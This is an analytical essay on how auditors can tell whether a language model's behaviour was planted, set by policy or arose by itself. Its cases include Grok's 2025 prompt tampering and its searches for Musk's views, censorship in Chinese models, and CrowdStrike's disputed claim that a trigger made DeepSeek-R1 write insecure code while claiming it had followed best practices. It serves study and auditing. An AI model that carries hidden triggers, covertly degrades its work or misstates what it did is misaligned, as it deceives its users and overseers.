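If the developer publishes the system prompt, the evaluator can supply it through the API, confirm that the behaviour appears, and then remove the prompt line by line. This works only if the published prompt is the one in use. Willison notes in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that xAI updated its public collection of Grok prompts by hand, and argues that the collection should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

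A model will sometimes repeat its system prompt when asked. The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, obtained Grok 4's system prompt this way, along with the instructions for its search tool. A recovered prompt may be incomplete or partly invented, so the evaluator should ask again in new sessions and compare the wording. One user who asked Grok 4 Heavy got a message that it was unable to show its prompt, which Willison later thought might be a display fault rather than deliberate secrecy. Another user did get a prompt, but Willison noted that Heavy might have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt by searching the web. A better check is to run the model through the API with and without the recovered text. If the behaviour appears only with the text, the text is enough to cause it there, even if some lines are missing.

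If the system prompt is unknown, the evaluator can still ask the same questions in the app and through the API, and repeat them over time. An abrupt change in the answers on a day when the developer announced no new model would suggest that the prompt or the service changed, although the developer may have updated the weights without saying so.

An evaluator can test some filters separately from the model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's website appears to pass both the user's request and the model's answer through a moderation filter that OpenAI also offers through its API. An evaluator can therefore send the wedding request directly to this filter. If the filter flags only the version that names the religion, it could account for a refusal in the app. If it doesn't flag the request, the app may still have another filter,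 like the one that blocked "David Mayer".

### The Grok episodes of 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain Grok's behaviour four times in 2025. The evidence about the cause was different each time.

In February, users reading Grok's system prompt found the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI, denied that Musk was involved, and said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. xAI confirmed that the line was real, and its wording makes both the trigger and the intended behaviour clear. Measuring how much the line affected Grok's answers would still require a test with and without it.

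The February behaviour is harder to classify as planted or policy-induced. In a post that Willison quotes, Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone. If xAI let its staff edit the prompt on their own judgement, the line was a short-lived policy, but if xAI required approval, the behaviour was planted, even though users could read the instruction.

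On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. The behaviour stopped within hours. This pattern suggested a change to the prompt or the service, because an association learned from training text would be more likely to surface on related subjects and wouldn't normally appear and vanish in a day.

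xAI then said that somebody had modified the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the edit had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what happened to the people involved.

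On this account, the behaviour was planted, because someone deliberately inserted an instruction without the company's permission. The trigger was the instruction, which the model read along with every question. The timing supports xAI's claim about where the instruction was inserted, but the only evidence that it was unauthorised is the company's own statement. IT-Online reports that xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

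Those published prompts misled people in July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Another instruction was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from the published prompt that same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Willison's best guess was that the two published instructions caused this behaviour.

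xAI later blamed something else. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a code update late on 7 July had added a set of obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had traced the behaviour through "multiple ablations and experiments" to three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Willison reports that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts.

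Ablation is the right test for this, but xAI's statement included no refusal rates, sample sizes or other results that an outsider could check. Its explanation is still testable. If the instruction to reflect a post's tone was responsible, Grok should have produced more extremist replies in threads that already contained extremist posts, and a tester who asked isolated questions might then have missed much of the problem. If xAI's account is right, the July behaviour was an unintended effect of the company's own old instructions and was not planted.

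Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a system prompt tweak couldn't push other models into such behaviour. An evaluator could test this by adding the three lines to the system prompts of several other models. If only Grok produced extremist posts, both its weights and the prompt would have to be part of the explanation, and fixing the prompt would leave part of the problem in place.

The last episode involved Grok 4, released on 9 July. When users asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. Neither the system prompt nor the search instructions he recovered mentioned Musk.

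When he then changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. Jeremy Howard, who had drawn attention to the habit, found that less sensitive topics did not trigger it, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*. The trigger therefore seems to have been a request for Grok's own opinion on a contentious subject. But these were only a few attempts, and in another user's test Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead.

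Willison guessed that Grok often searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because its prompt said xAI had built it and the model linked xAI to its owner, Musk. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. If it is right, the searches resulted from an innocuous prompt line about who built Grok, a search tool and something learned in training. Removing the line about xAI and checking whether the searches stopped would test this. xAI instead added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from Musk's stated beliefs. Even if that stopped the searches, it wouldn't show what had caused them, because a prompt can suppress a habit that began in training.

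The recovered prompts make it unlikely that an explicit instruction caused the searches. The searches could have arisen naturally from what Grok had learned about its owner, or as a side effect of its post-training. Outside tests also can't rule out that somebody secretly trained it to defer to Musk.

### Published rules as predictions

When a rule has been published, an evaluator should write down in advance which requests it covers, which similar requests it doesn't cover, how the answers should change and from what date. For Grok 4's new instruction, an evaluator would predict that the model searched for Musk's posts less often after xAI added it, and that the searches become more common again when someone runs the same model without the instruction.

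The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had adopted at different times. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the prompt from 16 May, but said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents when given the one from early July, which included an instruction to be politically incorrect. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. The prompts therefore seem to have caused much of the slant, although using an old prompt with a newer model might not exactly reproduce what users saw at the time.

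The overall shift was more mixed. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A prediction that the prompts would move every answer to the right would therefore have failed. If that means 22 and 14 questions, random changes with equal odds of going left or right would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Most of the leftward changes concerned social issues such as abortion, while rightward changes were particularly common on government and the economy.

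A close match between a rule and a behaviour doesn't prove that the rule caused it. The published line about politically incorrect claims matched the extremist posts of July in subject and timing, but xAI's own tests led it to attribute the posts to lines that outsiders couldn't see. The Decoder reports that on 15 July xAI restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers, which it would have been less likely to do if it had traced the posts to that permission.

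The rule may also be a response to the behaviour. OpenAI added the line about goblins to the Codex prompt to suppress mentions of them, but someone who found the line might assume that it had caused them. Removing it and counting the mentions would correct that mistake. A developer might also notice that a model already refuses religious toasts, decide that this is sensible and write it into a published policy. The rule would then match the behaviour without having caused it. Testing a version of the model from before the policy could reveal this, unless the developer had already been training on an unpublished draft.

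A law or a widespread attitude can also influence both the developer's rules and the training text, so that each would lead the model to refuse the same requests. If the developer has trained the rule into the weights, the system prompt has no line to remove, and the evaluator has to fall back on requests where the rule and the training data would lead to different responses, such as the toast for a tiny religion.

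## Comparisons across developers, languages and topics

Evaluators who can't change a model's training or system prompt can still choose which models to question, in which languages and on which topics. Suppose the wedding refusals occur only in models from one country, whose law restricts religious content. The law is an obvious explanation, but the text on that country's websites or the habits its developers share could also explain the refusals. Such comparisons are not controlled experiments, so several possible causes vary at once.

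### Nine models and 145 questions

The best-known study of this kind is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They questioned four models from Chinese developers (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five from elsewhere (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). They tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the other seven in 2023.

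Each of the 145 questions begins "Please tell me about" and names a person, event, law or organisation. Pan and Xu took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model all the questions in each of 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, but could not complete 100 conversations with Ernie Bot at every setting.

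BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

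Each of the four Chinese models refused more often than any of the five others. If a developer's country had nothing to do with refusals, the chance of the four Chinese models ranking highest would be 1 in 126. But three of the five others come from OpenAI and two are versions of Llama 2, so the study is closer to a comparison of four developers with two, for which the same calculation gives 1 in 15. Asking each model 14,500 questions gives a precise refusal rate for that model but doesn't add developers to the sample.

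### From each contrast to a cause

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese companies deliberately restrict their models to comply with government rules. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites separatism or subversion. Pan and Xu use three more comparisons to test this explanation against others.

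Pan and Xu argue that if Chinese training text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did, but the gap between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between models from Chinese developers and those from other developers. Pan and Xu conclude that training text can't account for the whole difference between developers.

Pan and Xu's reasoning would hold if a model couldn't use what it had learned in Chinese when answering in English, but it can. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, Chinese news articles also changed a model's answers in English. Suppose censored Chinese text is the only reason that a model refuses 40% of questions in Chinese, and that 70% of this effect carries over to English. The model would then refuse 28% of questions in English. The gap between the two languages would be 12 points, and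 the gap in Chinese with a foreign model that never refuses would be 40. An auditor reasoning as Pan and Xu do would look for another cause of the remaining 28 points, although the censored text caused those too.

A better argument is that the foreign models also learned from Chinese web pages, including state media, but refused almost nothing in Chinese. Some exposure to such text is therefore not enough to produce refusals on this scale. However, Chinese developers may train on far more of it, and on text from domestic platforms that foreign developers rarely collect.

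The second contrast uses 30 of the 145 questions, on less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu's examples include Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution, the law against domestic violence and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and the gap between them and the other models shrank. DeepSeek's answers were also longer. With refusals excluded, they averaged about 600 characters on the less sensitive questions and 425 on the full set, while GPT-4's averaged 413 and 382.

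A model that is generally weak or generally cautious should do badly on both sets of questions, so this contrast counts against those explanations. It is much weaker evidence against censored training text as the cause, because of how Pan and Xu chose the 30 topics. They first selected topics by their own judgement, then checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on each one. Topics that pass this check are also likely to be well covered in Chinese training data. A model with no rule about political topics might therefore describe the 1911 Revolution well but be unable to describe a protest that censors erased from the web.

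The way Pan and Xu counted refusals makes ignorance harder to rule out. They looked for short answers containing certain phrases, including the Chinese for "I do not know" as well as "I cannot", so an honest admission of ignorance could count as a refusal. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the most famous cases, though. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, a category that includes the Tiananmen protests, and Frank's experiments showed that some Chinese models can give accurate answers on subjects they normally censor. An auditor could separate ignorance from censorship by adding topics that are rare in Chinese text for other reasons, such as minor foreign politicians. If a model admits ignorance about these but apologises for being unable to discuss a Chinese dissident, missing text doesn't explain the apology.

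The third contrast is timing. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused 10% of the questions, while the three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. The models from outside China changed little over the same period. This rise is consistent with the rules causing refusals, but only one of the Chinese models tested predates them. ChatGLM also has academic origins, which Pan and Xu suggest might explain its openness. Its 10% refusal rate was still well above the 2.8% of the foreign model that refused most often, so something was already causing refusals before the rules applied. Chinese technology companies had long been responsible for removing forbidden content from their platforms, so even models released before August 2023 were subject to some government pressure. A convincing test would compare versions from before and after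 that date for each of several developers.

Pan and Xu say that their study is observational, compares models at particular moments, and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. They claim only that alternative explanations can't account for the whole difference and that regulation "may be an important factor".

Pan and Xu's paper also contains evidence that doesn't depend on refusal rates. The Chinese internet regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign describes companies improving their systems for blocking politically sensitive content. Policy records like this can establish intent, although this one describes events after Pan and Xu's 2023 tests. The report also says that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources. If a developer removes text from its training data to satisfy a regulator, the resulting gap in the model's knowledge is policy-induced, so showing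 that refusals come from missing text would not show that they arose naturally.

One of Pan and Xu's examples may be a side effect of policy. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong might be the reason. This is a guess, and their 30 less sensitive questions include one about Mao himself. Asking about other sections of the wall and other sites with such inscriptions would test the explanation.

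### Changing only the country in the request

Comparing whole groups of developers can give unstable results. Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese-developed models with four American ones on 58 harmful political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones, by a margin 18.4 points larger on the political requests than on the non-political ones. But when the researchers reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in all 70 possible ways, 24% of the assignments produced a difference at least as large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, the estimate fell to −0.9 points.

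Their stronger test compares each model's responses to the same request when only the setting changes. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a peaceful petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user towards official channels. The table gives refusal rates in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
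|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Neither general caution nor a failure to understand the requests can explain why the same model responds differently to otherwise identical requests. When the researchers asked the four Chinese-developed models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, three completed the whole task and recognised 95.2% of the political criticism as involving no organising. Yet the four models together had refused 42% of requests to express such criticism.

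The cause of the sensitivity to China remains open because, as Liu and colleagues say, a model's origin "bundles" regulation with training data, architecture and alignment choices, and their design can't separate these factors. The American models also refused far more often when the setting was China, although their developers don't answer to Chinese regulators in the same way, so sensitivity to China is not by itself a sign of Chinese regulation. The effect is larger in the Chinese-developed models, at 62 points compared with 23, but the extra 39 points could come from any of the bundled factors.

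When the test was run in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and abroad shrank by about 42 points, to roughly 20. If Chinese text were the main cause of the gap and had its strongest effect in Chinese, one might expect the gap to grow. But the models also avoided requests differently, giving evasive or heavily qualified answers 23% of the time in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widened the gap again but did not fully restore it.

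### American models and foreign speech laws

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found a related pattern in a larger set of countries. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests ten commercial models on requests for flyers and poems that criticise governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about restrictive countries and 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists the restrictive countries as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the permissive jurisdictions as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

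The Board sent its requests from Australia to servers mainly in the United States. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) points out that the pattern therefore can't just reflect a company applying Chinese law to users who seem to be in China.

*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives results for individual models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and all five about Thailand's king, but wrote all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every request about Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but wrote all five flyers about Turkey's president. With only five attempts, a model that refuses every time could have a true refusal rate as low as 48%, the lower bound of an exact 95% interval.

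Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write any of the five flyers about Cambodia's king, while Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for political material about any country. A single company rule applied the same way to every model wouldn't produce this difference.

The models often gave local law as their reason, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in the Thai and Cambodian cases nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. A model's stated reason doesn't prove what caused its answer, but it suggests how the pattern could have arisen without anyone intending it. If a developer trained a model to avoid helping people break the law or endanger themselves, and the model learned from ordinary text that insulting the Thai king is a crime, the combination would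 produce the refusals without any rule about Thailand. The Board leaves open whether the pattern comes from "intentional design choices".

An evaluator could test this explanation by inventing a kingdom, asking the model for a flyer that insults its king, and stating in half of the requests that insulting the king is a crime there. If refusals rise only when the request mentions the law, the model is reacting to illegality. Adding that the user lives in Australia and will hand out the flyer in Australia would show whether refusals also depend on where the law applies.

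### Refusals in six languages

Using more languages helps distinguish a reaction to one language from generally poor performance in languages other than English. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, examined 156,486 answers from 14 models to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. They used the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). About 3.3% of the answers were refusals.

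Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused particularly often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China, but Arabic was the language in which they refused most often. Mistral, a French model, also refused most often in Arabic, so a high refusal rate in one language needn't reflect the politics of the countries where it is spoken. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. An auditor who found the same pattern after testing only Chinese-developed models might have taken it for a sign of Chinese policy.

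Simplified and traditional Chinese make a closer comparison than Chinese and English. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), cited by Noels and colleagues, found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when questioned in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, but not in traditional ones. A Western company is unlikely to have a rule for only one script, so the difference more likely comes from the text the models were trained on in each.

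Noels and colleagues also used the form of each refusal to infer its source. They attribute error messages and stock replies to filters outside the model, and varied refusals to its training. This is a useful first guess, but a model can also learn a stock reply. DeepSeek-R1-70B can produce "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" from its weights alone. Comparing the settings with and without default filters also needs care, because the researchers used a different version of Gemini for each.

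They make no claim about intent, which they say is often impossible to assess. One refusal was Gemini asking whether the user meant Michael Collins the Irish revolutionary or Michael Collins the American astronaut.

### Models with a shared base

Comparing related models allows a stronger inference because they have more in common. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with two models derived from it. DeepSeek made the first, DeepSeek-R1-70B, by training Llama further on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The American company Perplexity then retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove political censorship and named the result R1-1776.

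The researchers used an automated search that collects possible forbidden topics from a model and tests each one with several requests. They counted a topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half of the requests about it.

| Model | Refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | In none of the categories |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | In every category, including Taiwan, protests and human rights |
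| R1-1776, stored in 8 bits | In ten categories |
| R1-1776, at its normal 16-bit precision | In none of those ten |

Llama and DeepSeek-R1-70B share an architecture and everything Llama learned from its general training text. Neither the architecture nor that shared learning can explain the difference between the models by itself, so DeepSeek's further training must have contributed. Pan and Xu could not establish this by comparing models built separately. The comparison also weakens the idea that Chinese-developed models refuse only because their base models learned from a censored web, since this base model came from Meta.

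The shared base doesn't show why the further training had this effect. DeepSeek may have wanted the smaller model to refuse, or it may have copied R1's answers to teach reasoning and left the refusals in. R1 could have learned those refusals from a rule, its own training text or both. DeepSeek-R1-70B also refused requests involving academic dishonesty, which Llama accepted, so the training made it more cautious outside politics too. Rager and colleagues say their method can't identify the source of refusals, and that distinguishing deliberate training from accidental generalisation requires access to the data.

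The search can also miss topics. When the researchers tested it on Tülu 3, whose safety training data is public, the search found 83% of the 36 topics that the data teaches the model to refuse. A topic's absence from the list is therefore only moderate evidence that a model will discuss it.

The two copies of R1-1776 differ only in how precisely the computer stores each weight, yet the 8-bit copy refused to explain the Tiananmen protests and the 16-bit copy explained them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the 8-bit version. An auditor who tested that service might have concluded that Perplexity's policy was to censor Chinese politics, when the company had trained the model not to. A likely explanation is that Perplexity's training had suppressed the model's inherited tendency to refuse without removing it, and that rounding the weights undid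 some of the suppression. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

### Refusal and favourable wording

A model may refuse some questions about a government and praise that government when it answers others. These two behaviours can come from different parts of training. Any training text about a government can affect how a model describes it. A refusal worded as an AI assistant's apology is more specific, and usually comes from post-training or a filter. The praise could therefore be naturally occurring and the refusals policy-induced, even in the same model.

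The language of a question can affect how favourable a model's answer is even when the model doesn't refuse to answer. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, but Osmonbekov reports that in comparisons by Waight and colleagues, its Chinese answer was the more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time. A developer could also train a model to refuse questions about a leader without changing how it describes him when it does answer.

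In DeepSeek-R1-70B, refusals and answers that follow the Chinese Communist Party's official position probably have a common source. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Rager and colleagues found that it skipped this step in 96% of refusals. It also skipped it in some longer answers that followed the party's position, which they interpret as a sign that the model had memorised approved responses. However, skipping the reasoning doesn't reliably indicate censorship, because the model also did so before short, harmless answers. When the researchers forced it to skip the reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

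Refusals can also distort a measurement of wording, because they remove answers from the comparison. Suppose a model answers 50 mild and 50 sensitive questions in English, and 30 of the mild answers and 10 of the sensitive ones are favourable to the government, which is 40% overall. In Chinese, it gives the same mild answers but refuses all the sensitive questions, so 30 of its 50 answers, or 60%, are favourable. The language appears to have changed the wording, even though no answer has become more favourable. The auditor should compare wording only on questions that the model answers in both languages, and report refusals separately.

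Counting refusals alone has the opposite weakness, since it can miss answers that are evasive or leave out facts. Noels and colleagues found that Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out facts that at least 80% of the other models' valid answers included. In the English results on alleged crimes, though, only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any fact that met this threshold. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also shorter in general, so some of the omissions may reflect brevity. Pan and Xu's count, which includes only short answers containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", would miss many of the evasive Chinese answers that Liu and colleagues describe.

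## A disputed case: DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for the same programming task when its system prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike is a security vendor, so it stands to gain when companies worry about insecure code. But it published its prompt structure and sample sizes, so outsiders can check much of its reasoning.

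Some readers took the result as a sign of sabotage. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, quotes the US congressman Darin LaHood as saying it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". A policy brief from FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, linked the result to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

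### CrowdStrike's experiment

CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of the full R1 model, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and usually added who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike used 121 versions of this prompt, including one with nothing added. R1 answered every task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 answers.

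An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying the vulnerable ones.

R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the prompt, compared with 16% for one of the Western models. The figure rose to 27.2% when R1 was told it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the published figures give 43%.

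In one example from the report, R1 was asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote passwords or keys directly into the code, produced invalid PHP, and claimed to have followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, it built a website for Uyghurs whose administration panel was open to anyone. Its website for a football fan club had milder flaws, but the Uyghur prompt combined several triggers, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

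### How strong the result is

Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also has 250 answers and all the answers are independent, the test statistic is:

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.231 is the vulnerable share of both groups combined. The p-value is about 0.03, and the 95% interval for the trigger effect is about 1 to 16 percentage points.

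This would be modest evidence if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison, but it had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline. Holm's procedure therefore requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. Even if the baseline were known to be exactly 19%, the p-value for Tibet would be about 0.001, which is still too high.

CrowdStrike says that several modifiers had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name the test or give p-values. It may have pooled configurations. Its lists produce exactly 121 configurations if it combined 12 general contexts with nine places or groups (counting "none" as an option in both lists) and tested 13 named organisations separately. There would then be 3,000 answers to Tibet prompts in total. A rise from 20% to 23% between two groups of that size would give a p-value of about 0.005, which would still be significant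 after correcting for eight places or groups. CrowdStrike could settle this by publishing the pooled rates. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results, because it gives the vulnerability rate for only one very specific Tibet scenario.

The assumption of independence could bias the p-value in either direction. Under Miller's method, the standard error depends on how much the trigger effect varies across the 50 tasks. If the effect's standard deviation across tasks is 20 points, the p-value falls to about 0.004. If it is 40 points, because the Tibet trigger badly affects some tasks and not others, the p-value rises to about 0.15.

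The baseline also isn't a matched control, because the Tibet prompt mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system. Press coverage of CrowdStrike's work in September 2025 included a better comparison. *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, a TechSpot article by midian182, reports that 22.8% of R1's answers had flaws when the request mentioned industrial control systems but no particular group. If that figure comes from the same experiment, it is 57 answers out of 250. The industrial setting then accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and Tibet for the other 4.4, a difference with a p-value of about 0.26.

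Some of the difference could also come from the judge, if its error rate changes when the trigger is present. For example, 10% of R1's answers could be vulnerable in both conditions, with the judge catching 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flagged 11% of the safe answers at baseline and 20% when comments in the code mention Tibet, the measured rates would be about 19% and 27%. CrowdStrike's single accuracy figure for the judge can't rule this out.

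### The failed replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four attempts by Kroiz and Singh to reproduce the effect. They did the work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

1. They followed CrowdStrike's approach with two of its prominent triggers and a control, using 20 tasks with five answers each. An LLM judge scored the code from 1 to 5.
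2. They replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question suited to each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a user's input.
3. They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general, using problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and others modelled on real software repairs.
4. They ran two triggers and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security dataset by Meta and CrowdStrike. This test uses static analysis, in which a program checks the code for known kinds of flaw, so it doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

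None of the security tests showed a noticeable difference, and R1 solved the general programming problems normally. Kroiz and Singh caution that their failure to find a difference may be due to their method. CrowdStrike's report omits many details of the design, and neither Kroiz nor Singh has a background in security, which might have helped them write the judge's instructions.

Their first test was also too small to show much. The table assumes a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, independent answers and conditions of equal size.

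| True rates, without and with the trigger | Answers per condition | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 100 | 28% |
| 19% and 27.2% | 250 | 59% |
| 19% and 27.2% | 410 | 80% |
| 85% and 90% | 100 | 19% |
| 85% and 90% | 680 | 80% |

With 100 answers per condition, a replication would miss an effect as large as CrowdStrike's nearly three times out of four. Even 410 answers per condition may be too few if CrowdStrike's figure was inflated because it was selected from 120 comparisons. A replication needs about 1,600 answers per condition to detect a true rise from 19% to only 23%.

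The last two rows are there because R1's code counted as vulnerable 85% of the time in the test with the five-point scale, even without a trigger. A 43% increase from that level would take the rate above 100%, so the effect has to be expressed another way, such as in odds. By CrowdStrike's figures, the trigger multiplies the odds of vulnerable code by about 1.6, which would raise 85% only to 90%. A test with 100 answers per condition would detect that increase 19% of the time. If the trigger instead added 8.2 points, as in CrowdStrike's test, the chance of detecting it would be about 47%.

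The gap between 19% and 85% also suggests that the two studies measured different things. Kroiz and Singh counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable, and CrowdStrike doesn't state its cut-off. One reader who looked through the answers agreed that the code was very insecure, so Kroiz and Singh's tasks may have been harder than CrowdStrike's.

The first test's null result should change anyone's mind only a little. Suppose someone initially gives CrowdStrike's effect a 50% chance of being real. A null result has a probability of 0.72 if the effect is real and 0.95 if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule their estimate falls only to 43%. The static analysis test is better evidence. It had about a 64% chance of detecting the effect if each condition covered all 282 samples and the analysis flagged flaws as often as CrowdStrike's judge did. A null result from this test alone would lower the same 50% to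 about 27%. But static analysis can miss the flaws that a trigger produces, and the true chance of detection would then be lower.

### A later study of five models

The most similar later study is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a US defence contractor. The report recommends banning Chinese models from government work. Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the technical appendix, its system prompt had almost the same opening as CrowdStrike's. It also included neutral controls that CrowdStrike's list lacks, such as a local restaurant and a hobby photographer.

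The study tested DeepSeek V4-Pro instead of R1 and mainly compared a neutral prompt with one that mentioned a US federal agency, so it was not a direct replication. The published results include no code-security figures for Tibet or Falun Gong. Fox News reports that mentioning the agency increased vulnerabilities by 130% in code written by Alibaba's Qwen, 20% in MiniMax's and 5% in DeepSeek's, but reduced them by 18% in Claude's. Naming a customer can therefore also make code safer.

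Booz Allen gives no confidence intervals. It ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many prompts, so a 5% change in DeepSeek's results could easily be noise. A representative told Fox News that the team had accessed the Chinese models online, so hidden prompts or filters could also have affected the results.

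Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. The independent researcher Lennart Heim told Fox News that he found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the published evidence was not enough to verify the causal claims.

### The refusals

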